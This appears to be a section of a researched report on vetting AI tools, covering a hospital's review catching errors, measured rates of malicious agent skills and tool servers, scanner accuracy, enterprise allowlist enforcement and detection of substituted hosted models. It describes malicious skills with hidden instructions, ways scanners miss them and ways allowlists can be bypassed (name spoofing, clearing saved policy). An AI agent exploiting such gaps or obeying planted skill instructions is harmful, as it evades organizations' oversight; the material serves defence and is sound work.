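Duke offers the clearest evidence that reviewing AI can catch dangerous mistakes. In April 2026, clinicians testing a task that writes discharge summaries noticed that Scout sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, so only someone who knew how doctors write such notes would have spotted the error. Duke changed the task to copy medication details word for word and banned dose calculations, first in that task and later for every user. None of the faulty summaries entered a patient's chart.

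A different defect turned up in May, after the security office and the oversight committee had both approved Scout. If one of its search components failed partway through, Scout could write an answer without any evidence. The developers moved the evidence check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every release. The security review had caught neither defect because it was designed to look for data leaks and misuse. People found both by testing the tool, which suggests that testing should continue after formal approval.

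In an earlier randomized trial, Scout cut the time to complete tasks by 37.6% without making the answers less accurate. Reviewers checked 187 of its claims and found none that it had made up, but if those claims were a random sample, the true rate of made-up claims could still be as high as about 1.6%. Yeh and colleagues did not study whether patients fared better or worse after the wider launch.

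Other hospitals report that they check their AI, but not what the checks prevented. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their records systems, according to ASTP, the federal office for health technology. Healthcare Dive reports that 82% of those hospitals evaluated it for accuracy and 79% evaluated or monitored it after launch. In a separate survey covered by Advisory Board, which asked different questions, only 22% of respondents said they could produce a complete audit trail for their AI within 30 days. Without those records, a hospital would struggle to find out which patients a faulty tool had affected. Duke logs every use of a saved task, so it can identify the people who relied on a faulty one.

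Hospitals sometimes drop a tool after choosing it. FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled an AI billing product before launch because it was much harder to install than FMOL had been told, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*. The cancellation saved money and trouble, but like most of Stanford's refusals, it is not an example of preventing harm to patients.

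FedRAMP's published totals have the same limitation, because they count authorizations and not breaches. With the change to 20x, researchers could compare security incidents at services authorized under the old and new processes, adjusting for how many agencies use each service and how sensitive the data is. For hospitals, the most informative cases would be tools that one hospital refused and a similar one accepted, since the second hospital's records could show whether the refusal prevented harm.

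## Measurements of public registries of models, tool servers and skills

Stanford's reviewers can fully assess about four AI systems a year. Public registries list tens of thousands of skills and tool servers, and many let almost anyone publish. An organization that lets staff install from a registry therefore relies heavily on the registry's own checks. Researchers have measured how large these registries are, how fast they change, how many of their listings are harmful and how well automated scanners detect the harmful ones. Most measurements cover skills, and the latest date from July 2026.

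### Growth and public scrutiny

The best-documented registry is ClawHub, where people share skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub grew in 91 days from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June. Growth then slowed. In the 22 days to July 14, the registry lost 1,601 of its June listings and gained about 4,500 new ones, roughly 200 a day.

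ClawHub holds only a fraction of the skills in circulation. For *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from ClawHub, two other marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub.

Users leave little feedback to guide newcomers. In June, 77.86% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had any comment. A star is weak evidence because people can give one without reading the skill.

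Xiong and Zhang also searched the 64,324 skills whose text they could read for signs of privileged capabilities, such as running commands, using the network or reading passwords. They found at least one sign in 85.06% of them. This probably overstates how many skills are powerful, because their software matched patterns in the text and could count a web address as network access. They have not yet checked how often its matches are right, and what a skill can do depends on the permissions of the agent that loads it. Still, an organization that rejected every skill with such signs would reject most of the registry.

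Evidence conflicts on whether a skill's popularity can substitute for review. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, audited 2,500 ClawHub skills and report that over 90% of the most popular ones failed. The audit is strict, blocking any skill that fails even one initial check, so failure is weak evidence that a skill is malicious. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, Skills.sh. They also found malicious skills with high download counts, which attackers can inflate. They work for Snyk, which sells security scanners.

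Popularity may be more useful for deciding what to review first. On ClawHub, the top 10% of skills account for 46.93% of downloads, so a reviewer who starts with those skills covers a lot of use.

### Tool servers that vanish or change hands

Tool servers can appear and disappear even faster than skills. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched for MCP servers that anyone on the internet could reach and confirmed 640 over four rounds in July 2026. Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third round, 41.6% were gone about three days later.

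Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. But some of the servers may have been experiments, and others may have moved to a new address or gone offline briefly. A company that chooses its servers from well-known suppliers would probably see less turnover. But if even a small share of approved servers disappear, an allowlist will gradually accumulate dead addresses.

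Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, studied 67,057 servers in six registries and found that someone else can often claim a dead address. Four of the registries only list links to files stored elsewhere and don't keep checking who owns the destination. If a developer deletes or renames an account, an attacker may be able to register the old name and put a different server behind the same link. On one registry, the published set-up examples also exposed some developers' access tokens, which an attacker could use to alter a genuine server. In both cases, an allowlist that checks only the address would admit the server.

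Skills have the same weakness. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose listings pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an attacker could have taken over. The most popular of these skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers registered the old account names to keep attackers out. ClawHub is less exposed because it stores the files itself. An organization can get similar protection by keeping its own copy of each approved skill or checking its hash.

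Estimates of how many tool servers are unsafe vary with the method. Li and Gao analysed code and tool descriptions from the four link-only registries and identified 833 servers with exploitable vulnerabilities, plus 18 with suspicious descriptions. Padilla sent test requests to 414 running servers and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Guo and colleagues cite a study of 10,240 servers, which found that about 13% could perform high-risk operations that their descriptions didn't mention. The last figure may matter most for admission review, because both the reviewer and the model tend to rely on the description.

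### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone could exploit, though its author may mean no harm, while a malicious skill was built to harm the user. Headlines about unsafe skills often mix the two, even though their counts differ enormously.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They count deliberate attacks, careless code and risky habits as vulnerabilities, including not specifying which version of a software library to download. Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns severe enough to suggest malice, and some of those are probably innocent, because security testing tools contain code that looks like an attack. The researchers checked their detector against 200 skills that two people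 had labelled by hand. Of the skills it flagged, 86.7% were vulnerable, and it found 82.5% of all the vulnerable skills in the sample.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, an overlapping team (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched for malicious skills among 98,380 collected from the same two marketplaces in January 2026. Pattern matching and a language model narrowed these to 4,287 candidates. The team ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and recorded whether it sent them anywhere, contacted undisclosed addresses or unpacked hidden code. Two researchers independently examined the 762 candidates that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the team reported them.

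The true number is higher. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, so an attack that waits longer would not show up. The researchers rechecked a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and judged that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates would include about 80 more malicious skills. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that never activated during the test, so its behavior is unknown. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that had matched no suspicious pattern.

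Even so, most of the gap between 26.1% and 0.16% comes from what the researchers counted. An organization that wants to avoid careless code has to worry about perhaps a quarter of these skills, while deliberate attacks are much rarer and often better hidden.

### Why estimates for ClawHub differ so much

For ClawHub alone, published estimates of the share of malicious skills range from well under 1% to about 20%. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the 20% figure to the technology company Cisco, which said in March 2026 that one attack campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills on the registry. The security firm Koi Research had earlier found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and it later raised its count to 824 as the registry grew. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports Koi's figures and also gives the registry's own verdicts. Etteib,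 Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, ran a new detector on three marketplaces, including ClawHub, and checked its results by hand.

| Source | Date | ClawHub skills examined | Malicious | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Research | Early 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Company audit |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Staff confirmed some of the scanner's flags by hand |
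| Cisco | March 2026 | About 4,000, if the share is right | Over 800 | About 20% | Count for one campaign |
| Koc and colleagues | May 31, 2026 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | The registry's automated verdict |
| Etteib and colleagues | 2026 | 30,228 | 48 | 0.16% | Reviewers confirmed the detector's flags |

Cisco's share is probably based on an outdated registry size. Eight hundred skills is a fifth of 4,000, which is close to the number Snyk's team examined in early February. By March 9, ClawHub offered 18,412 skills, according to Holzbauer and colleagues, and 800 would have been about 4% of them.

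Snyk's count of 76 is low because its staff counted only the cases they had confirmed, and they did not have time to review every flag. The scanner had found a critical problem in 534 of the 3,984 skills, or 13.4%. Eight of the 76 confirmed skills were still available when the report came out. Koi's higher count covers nearly the same period, so many of the skills Snyk had not yet reviewed may well have been malicious.

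The later, lower figures come from a registry that had grown many times over and had begun to scan skills and remove the malicious ones. They also depend on how readily the method flags a skill as malicious. Etteib and colleagues set their detector to avoid false alarms, so it will miss more attacks.

The share of malicious skills can also change quickly because a single attacker can publish many at once. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills they identified to one operator who used a template to imitate well-known brands. One to three malicious skills per thousand seems a reasonable minimum for the average over a quiet period. During a campaign on a small registry, the rate can apparently exceed one in ten.

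### How the scanners work and how much they disagree

Registries can't manually review every skill. Labellers for *Agent Skills in the Wild* spent 15 to 30 minutes on each one. ClawHub instead uses three automated scanners, which Koc and colleagues describe.

VirusTotal passes the skill's files to about 70 antivirus engines and services that rate web addresses. It recognizes known malware well, but it can't determine whether a skill requests more access than its purpose requires. A static scanner searches code and text for patterns such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords, without running anything. It can't determine why a command is there. SkillSpector, made by the chip company NVIDIA, combines rules with a language model that reads the instructions and compares the skill's stated purpose with the access it requests. ClawHub gives all three results, along with details such as where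 the skill came from, to another language model, which rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

The scanners seldom flag the same skills. In the ClawHub data from May 31, at least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, but all three flagged only 468, or 0.69%. In 81.9% of the flagged cases, only one scanner had flagged the skill. Xiong and Zhang found similar disagreement in June. Of the 61,990 skills that all three scanners had covered, at least one scanner flagged 23,702 that another passed.

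The 0.69% overlap was bound to be small because VirusTotal and the static scanner each flagged fewer than 8% of skills, while SkillSpector flagged almost half. If each had flagged skills at random at its own rate, all three would have flagged about 167 of the same skills. The actual overlap was 468, almost three times as many, but agreement was still weak. No pair of scanners scored above 0.082 on a standard scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

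Koc and colleagues argue that the disagreement is useful because the tools detect different problems. Among the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector only 6.8%. Among the 25,504 it rated suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. This fits the idea that VirusTotal finds malware and SkillSpector finds excessive access. But the language model that produced the ratings was given the scanners' results, so the ratings can't independently confirm that either scanner was right. Koc and colleagues work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, which have an interest in these tools' reputations.

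One of their examples shows why excessive access is hard to judge. A skill for controlling a Roku device was rated suspicious even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it and it did what it promised. But it also contained ways to send commands that its description barely mentioned and that lacked clear access controls. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether to admit it.

Scanners also disagree about skills in other marketplaces. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, and all five flagged 33. Across the scanners and two marketplaces they studied, the share of skills that failed ranged from 3.79% to 41.93%. In their data, VirusTotal failed 36.2% of ClawHub's skills around March, compared with under 8% in the May data. The skills had changed in the meantime, and the registry may also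 have changed how it interpreted VirusTotal's results. If an organization automatically blocks whatever a scanner flags, its policy could in effect change without the organization deciding to change it.

### Accuracy against human judgment

When scanners disagree, either at least one is wrong or they are checking for different things. To find out how often each scanner is right, Xiong and Zhang had two people with experience in software security judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The two worked separately, then resolved their disagreements, and flagged 69 of the skills.

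| ClawHub scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of its flags that the reviewers shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Static scanner | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

The reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that warranted human review, for example about privacy or money, whether or not it was malicious. Antivirus engines aren't designed to detect careless handling of personal data, so VirusTotal's low sensitivity partly reflects this difference in purpose and doesn't show that it misses three-quarters of malware.

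The sample is also narrow. Xiong and Zhang wanted the reviewers to see exactly the files that the scanners had checked, so they used only skills whose current version matched a copy archived in March. Of the 61,990 skills, 276 qualified, and the percentages in the table are estimates for those 276. Skills that nobody has updated for months may differ from the rest. In this pool, the reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that all three scanners passed, so a pass from all three is only weak evidence that a skill is safe.

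Ou and colleagues tested more directly how well scanners detect malicious skills. They ran existing scanners and their own new one, SkillLite, on the 157 confirmed cases and 299 harmless skills.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 81.5% | 26.4% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 15.9% | 13.7% |
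| SkillSpector with a language model | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| SkillWard | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Skill Vetter | 89.2% | 23.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87.3% | 16.7% |
| SkillLite | 73.7% | 4.8% |

Scanners that relied on rules alone caught very few malicious skills. The scanners that caught over 80% of the malicious skills also flagged between a sixth and a quarter of the harmless ones. On a registry where nearly everything is harmless, that would create a heavy burden of false alarms. SkillSpector with a language model flagged harmless skills about as often as malicious ones. However, Ou and colleagues were studying small models that an organization can run on its own computers, so the existing scanners might do better with the larger models their makers intended.

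A single operator made more than half of the 157 skills from a template, so a scanner's score could depend heavily on whether it detects that template. The scanner might perform much better or worse against a new attacker.

The same tools did far better on a larger benchmark, SkillTrustBench. SkillWard caught 82.1% of the malicious skills in that benchmark but 7.1% of the confirmed real ones, and Cisco's rules caught 71.3% and 7.2%, respectively. Buyers therefore need to know which malicious skills a vendor used to measure its detection rate.

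### What context and newer detectors add

Most scanners look at a skill in isolation, although many skills are part of a larger software project that would explain them. A skill that runs system commands may look alarming by itself but ordinary inside a project for managing servers. To test how much this context helps, Holzbauer and colleagues took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model scanner had flagged as high risk, and asked a model to compare each skill with the surrounding documentation and code. Only 15 of 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The check cost about one cent per skill.

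This suggests that many of the original flags were false alarms, but it doesn't show that the other 2,872 cases were safe. To save money, the model read at most 200 lines of documentation and three code files per project, and an attacker could write a convincing project around a malicious skill. Two researchers checked 20 of the flagged projects by hand. All 18 that were still available looked harmless, but even if 15% of such projects were malicious, there would be about a one in twenty chance of finding none in a sample of 18. The method also can't be used on ClawHub's skills, which come without a surrounding project. Checking the surrounding project therefore seems useful for deciding which flags to examine first, but too risky to rely on for dismissing them.

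Etteib and colleagues tried to make scanning cheaper. A small language model reads the whole skill, and software measures how much attention, or weight, the model gives each passage. A larger model then judges only the five passages that received the most attention. This relies on the assumption that hidden instructions can work only if the model attends to them. Scanning 134,934 skills this way cost about $34, compared with an estimated $76 for having the larger model read everything.

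The two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. They classed 80 as security-testing tools and 27 as false alarms, and could not agree on the other 121. The published precision of 83% leaves out the testing tools and the disputed cases. If every disputed skill were harmless, precision would fall to 47%. The reviewers disagreed on a third of the flags, which also suggests a limit on what any scanner can achieve, since people who have the full text often can't agree on the right answer.

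In a comparison on 65 of the malicious skills, the new detector caught 62, SkillSpector 13 and Cisco's scanner 10. The researchers drew these skills from those their own scan had already flagged, which gives their detector a large advantage. The detector also flagged seven of the 13 harmless skills in the comparison. In a laboratory test with planted instructions, where the researchers knew which skills were malicious, it caught 11 of 21 malicious skills and raised no false alarms. This test is a better guide to how much the detector misses, although 21 skills is a small sample.

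Newer detectors clearly improve on fixed rules and are cheap enough to run on everything, but none comes close to catching every malicious skill with few enough false alarms for a registry to block items automatically. They also check only the published version of a skill. In Snyk's scan of ClawHub, 2.9% of skills relied on outside web addresses for instructions or code. Their authors could change what these skills do after any scan, and an organization's approved copy would still match its hash.

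### Older extension stores and shared models

Earlier stores for software extensions had similar trouble even when they reviewed submissions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* cites research that identified 4,410 Chrome extensions that stole users' search queries and another 1,349 with a common security hole. Without a total, these counts don't give a rate. Other research, summarized by Koc and colleagues, found that many rule-breaking browser extensions resembled ones the store had already vetted, and that they stayed available after they were discovered. Reviewers apparently did not reliably apply what they had learned from one case to the next. Software that compares new submissions with past rejections could help with this.

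The store for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant is an even closer precedent. A study of 90,194 Alexa skills found that vetting was weak and that developers could change the program behind a skill after Amazon had approved it, a weakness hosted tool servers share.

OpenAI's GPT Store, where people share customized versions of ChatGPT, had a lower rate of detected problems. Researchers cited by Liu, Chen and colleagues found policy violations in 2,051 of 755,297 customized chatbots, or about 0.3%. These chatbots run on OpenAI's servers, so a bad one has less access to the user's computer than a malicious skill does.

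Model files that people download and run themselves carry a different risk, because some older file formats can run code as soon as a program opens the file. A malicious file can therefore attack a computer before anyone uses the model. The rates for skills don't apply to these files, which come from different authors and pass through different scanners. An organization can avoid this particular risk without reviewing each file if it allows only formats that store numbers and no code.

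## How current products enforce lists of AI models, tool servers and agents

An organization that does not trust a public registry's checks can keep its own list of what staff may install. Coding agents from several makers can now enforce such lists. How much protection a list gives depends on what the software checks against it and which computer runs the check.

### From a policy file to a tool server

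GitHub Copilot offers two ways to restrict tool servers. GitHub recommends the newer one, a file of managed settings that users cannot override. Allowlists in this file became generally available in August 2026, according to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026).

Suppose an administrator wants developers to have Playwright, a tool server that lets an agent operate a web browser. She adds an entry to the settings file and saves it in the company's GitHub account. Copilot on each developer's computer applies the change within about an hour, or as soon as the developer restarts it, according to GitHub (2026).

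An entry can identify a server by its web address, the exact command that starts it, or its name. Users choose the names, so GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* recommends using the address or command where identity matters. The Playwright server runs on the developer's own computer, so the administrator lists its command. GitHub's sample entry is "npx @playwright/mcp@latest", where npx is a program that downloads and runs a software package.

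When a developer sets up the server in the editor VS Code, the editor compares her command with the blocklist and the allowlist. If the command matches the blocklist, VS Code blocks the server even if the allowlist permits it. To pass the allowlist, the program and each of its arguments must match the entry exactly, and VS Code checks again after it fills in any variables. VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains that once the allowlist contains a command rule, local servers must match a command. The developer therefore could not get another server past the allowlist by naming it "playwright".

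The match is strict, but it checks only the request, not the program that npx fetches. Because the entry uses "latest", npx fetches the publisher's current version, so the code can change every day while the entry stays the same. The administrator could name an exact version instead, but she would then need a new entry for every update, as with a hash.

The managed list also has gaps. Administrators cannot block GitHub's built-in servers. In cloud sessions, the list does not cover servers that a code repository's custom agent profile adds, so administrators have to use a firewall to block the domains those servers need.

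Other agents leave a larger gap. VS Code can also run Anthropic's Claude agent and OpenAI's Codex, neither of which can enforce Copilot's managed settings, so VS Code disables both by default wherever those settings apply. An administrator can permit them, but their sessions then run without Copilot's controls on tool servers, plugins and permissions, so approving one more agent could weaken all the other lists.

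### GitHub's registry method

In GitHub's other method, the company hosts a private registry and chooses "Registry only". GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* says that Copilot then checks only a server's name or identifier and that users can get around the check by editing a configuration file. For example, a developer could give an unapproved server an approved server's name.

Enforcement of this method began unevenly. In September 2025, only the preview edition of VS Code blocked unlisted servers, according to GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders*. The regular edition displayed the registry but ran any server, whatever the administrator had chosen. GitHub promised that in October it would begin to check the commands, arguments and environment variables of local servers. (Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts.)

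By November the regular edition of VS Code enforced the list for companies that chose "Registry only", but Visual Studio, a separate Microsoft editor, still only displayed it. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* said that Copilot checked local servers by name alone, and advised companies with strict requirements to list only remote servers.

GitHub's current page on the registry method covers seven Copilot products, most with a minimum version, but the method still matches by name or identifier. GitHub added the comparison of commands and arguments to the managed settings instead, which in August 2026 covered VS Code, the Copilot app and Copilot's command-line tool. GitHub's reference now also includes JetBrains editors and cloud sessions, though support varies by setting. VS Code's documentation advises administrators to test a policy by trying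 a harmless operation it should block, because a setting can reach a computer without every agent on that computer enforcing it.

### Kiro, Amp and what happens when the list is missing

Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, is stricter about versions. According to *MCP*, a page of Kiro's documentation, a company using Kiro puts its list of allowed servers at a web address, and Kiro downloads it at startup and every 24 hours. Each entry must give one version, and Kiro rejects ranges such as "1.x". If the company removes a server from the list, Kiro shuts it down on users' computers. If the listed version changes, Kiro restarts the server with the new one.

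Kiro, though, lets developers set their own environment variables, which override those in the list. Anthropic notes that some variables change what code a program loads at startup, but its own product, Claude Code, does not compare variables when it matches a server's command. Another coding agent, Amp, blocks servers that set such variables, as well as options that would add or swap packages, according to its *MCP Registry Allowlist*. But it approves packages by name, so any version passes.

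*Enterprise governance*, a post by Yanchuleff, Rao and Satpati announcing Kiro's lists, says that Kiro enforces the lists "deterministically". But according to Kiro's documentation, the checks run on the user's computer, and someone with administrative access to it can bypass them. The checks also don't apply to people who sign in with a personal account.

Checks are harder to disable when they run somewhere other than the developer's computer. Amp's website checks the remote servers that people add in their settings, so a developer can't disable that check from her laptop. JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings* describes a gateway. Claude Code's allowlist contains the command that starts JFrog's program, which offers only the servers the company has allowed.

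The products also differ in what they do when they can't download the policy.

| Method | What a local server must match | If the download fails |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub managed settings | Exact command and arguments, if the administrator uses command rules | An older saved policy may apply, unless the administrator requires a fresh one |
| GitHub registry, in VS Code | Name or identifier | The last known restriction applies, but if none is saved, there is no restriction |
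| Kiro | Package and exact version | Kiro turns off all tool servers |
| Amp | Package name and type | The machine blocks every server it would start |

Amp and Kiro deny by default, so an outage can stop everyone's tool servers at once. Amp also requires every machine that does the checking to have access to the registry. If the registry is on a private network, Amp's website can't reach it, so all remote servers stay blocked.

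The registry method in VS Code can instead leave a developer unrestricted if one download fails on a new computer with no saved policy. Signing out clears the saved policy, so a developer might be able to recreate these conditions deliberately. Microsoft recommends a separate policy on the device for restrictions that must always apply.

Updates to the software that enforces a list can also change what the list does. Older versions of Claude Code checked the servers in a company's own fixed set against the allowlist, but newer versions mostly skip that check. Anthropic warns that any of those servers the company had blocked through the allowlist will start loading after the update, with no prompt or notice. Users can also add entries to Claude Code's allowlist from their own settings unless the administrator locks it.

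### Lists of models

GitHub and Kiro treat new models in opposite ways. Since August 26, 2026, Copilot has automatically made new models available to business customers unless an administrator opts out (GitHub, *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, 2026). This default does not apply to models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek's, or to models that GitHub's data retention agreement does not cover, such as Anthropic's Fable 5.

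Kiro also starts by allowing every model it supports, according to Kiro's *Governance*. But once an administrator turns on model restrictions, each new model stays off until someone approves it. Yanchuleff and colleagues argue that some companies need this because their legal or technical reviews take weeks. When models come out often, GitHub's default doesn't save those companies' reviewers any work. They still have to judge each model, but they do so after staff have started using it.

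The approval may also need to cover where the model runs. Kiro processes requests to some models within one region and requests to others anywhere in the world, so a company that restricts where its data may go would have to check this for each model.

### What counts as the same item

An allowlist entry is useful only if the item it later admits is the same one that someone approved. This is much easier to ensure for some kinds of AI than for others.

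| Item | What an entry can name | What can change under the same entry | Can the customer fix a version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | A hash of each file | The instructions, settings and software around the model | Yes, by keeping the files |
| Hosted model | The provider's name for it, sometimes with a date | Weights, hidden instructions, numerical precision, hardware | Only if the provider keeps its word |
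| Local tool server | A start command, or a package and version | With "latest", all of its code; with an exact version, its environment variables and anything it downloads | Mostly |
| Remote tool server | A web address | Its code, tools, descriptions and owner | No, unless the operator offers fixed versions |
| Skill | A name in a marketplace, or a hash of the files | By name, all of its text; by hash, any web page it sends the agent to | Yes, except for outside material |
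| Agent | A product name, account or credential | Its model, instructions, tools and memory | Only part by part |

Products often let the administrator decide whether an approval covers only a fixed version or later changes too. In Copilot, for example, an administrator can tie a plugin marketplace to one exact revision of its files or to a branch, whose contents change whenever someone adds to it. Both appear in the settings file as a single approved marketplace. The administrator can also force plugins from a marketplace to update automatically, which brings in security fixes along with anything else the publisher adds.

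### Why a customer can't hash a hosted model

Computing a hash requires the file, and a hosted model's weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider could publish a hash, but customers couldn't check that it matched the model they were using. Hashing the model's answers wouldn't identify it either, because identical requests can produce different answers. Models usually choose words partly at random, and even the probabilities behind those choices vary slightly, partly because a server processes each request in a batch with other people's.

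Cryptography could in principle prove which model produced an answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one system that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Another system needs less computation but requires the provider's cooperation. In practice, customers and researchers have to infer a model's identity from its behaviour.

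### Whether services deliver the model they name

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, then tested three popular ones, with eight models on each.

The researchers sent each service a set of questions designed to tell models apart and compared the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 model endpoints (addresses that each serve one model), 11 matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the right model only loosely. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, while the resold versions averaged about 37%.

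In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A cheating seller would have little reason to supply one, so these four are not evidence of fraud. Test error alone is unlikely to explain the rest. In a trial with known models, the test wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints, so 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. The trial was small, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend their results to the other 14 services. The results are even weaker evidence about official providers. But they do show that allowlisting a model by name gives little assurance if staff can choose where to buy it.

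A seller could also swap models for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests a way to detect this. An auditor runs the advertised model on her own computer, measures how improbable each of the service's answers is under that model, and counts the answers that stand out. Honest providers also change the answers, for example by adding hidden instructions or penalizing repetition. The method therefore first adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, since a substitute model changes only the answers it generates.

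On 26 endpoints that the researchers treated as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When they simulated a seller who substitutes another model for one request in ten, the new method detected the substitution within 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. Two older methods never detected it in the main comparison. The three weak results all involved the previous release of the same model, and in one the new method never raised an alarm. An audit costs less than 16 cents in fees, but the auditor needs the model's weights and so can't check closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude.

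For closed models, an auditor can compare the seller's answers with those of the official service. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions near the edge of what a model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints, though with so few endpoints the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 17%. The method treats the official service as the standard, so it can't show whether that service has changed since a reviewer approved it.

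### Silent changes at official providers

In 2025, faults in Anthropic's own infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company detected them. At the worst point they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. The model's name stayed the same, so every allowlist that named it continued to match. The change was accidental, but a customer whose agent began to make mistakes would have had the same problem if Anthropic had deliberately supplied a different model.

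Chauvin and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months to find out how common such changes are. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. They flagged an endpoint when those probabilities shifted far beyond their usual variation.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or about one change per endpoint every 14 months. They detected no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. All but three of the changes affected models with open weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the original.

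Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one change was probably superficial, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs the probabilities, which only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned. The 2026 paper avoids the need for probabilities by using questions on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, so that even a small change to the model can shift which answer it favors. The researchers tested that method on 131 endpoints.

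*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites older research showing that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months. But Chauvin and colleagues (2025) point out that this research compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. A customer who had chosen a dated version might not have experienced the change.

The hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. An organization could start a new review whenever an alarm occurs, so that approval would last until the model appears to change rather than permanently.

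### Signing models

Model signing applies the digital signatures described earlier to a model's files. The publisher hashes each file and signs the list of hashes, so anyone who downloads the model can check who published it and whether the files have changed.

A signature doesn't prove anything about how the model behaves. It is still valid if the publisher trained the model on poisoned data, or if an attacker tampered with the model before the publisher signed it. A signature also can't show that a hosted service is running the signed files. For an organization that runs its own models, though, signing removes the risk that someone replaced the file between the publisher and the organization's servers.

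### Identifying agents

An agent is harder to sign because its model, instructions, tools and memory may all change while it works. Most proposals therefore identify the running agent by a credential, much as a company identifies an employee by a login.

*AI Identity* (2026) surveys the available technology. SPIFFE, an open standard that predates AI agents, gives each running program a credential to show other programs. In Google's A2A protocol, an agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file listing its name, address, skills and login requirements. The Model Context Protocol now identifies agent software by a web address that the software controls, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Control of an address is useful evidence of who operates an agent, but the operator can change the agent at that address, just as the operator of a remote tool server can change the server.

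*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) lists several other proposals submitted as drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. One is an "Agent Name Service" modelled on the system that translates web addresses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have each proposed their own schemes, so an organization that lists agents by one company's identifiers may have trouble recognizing another company's agents.

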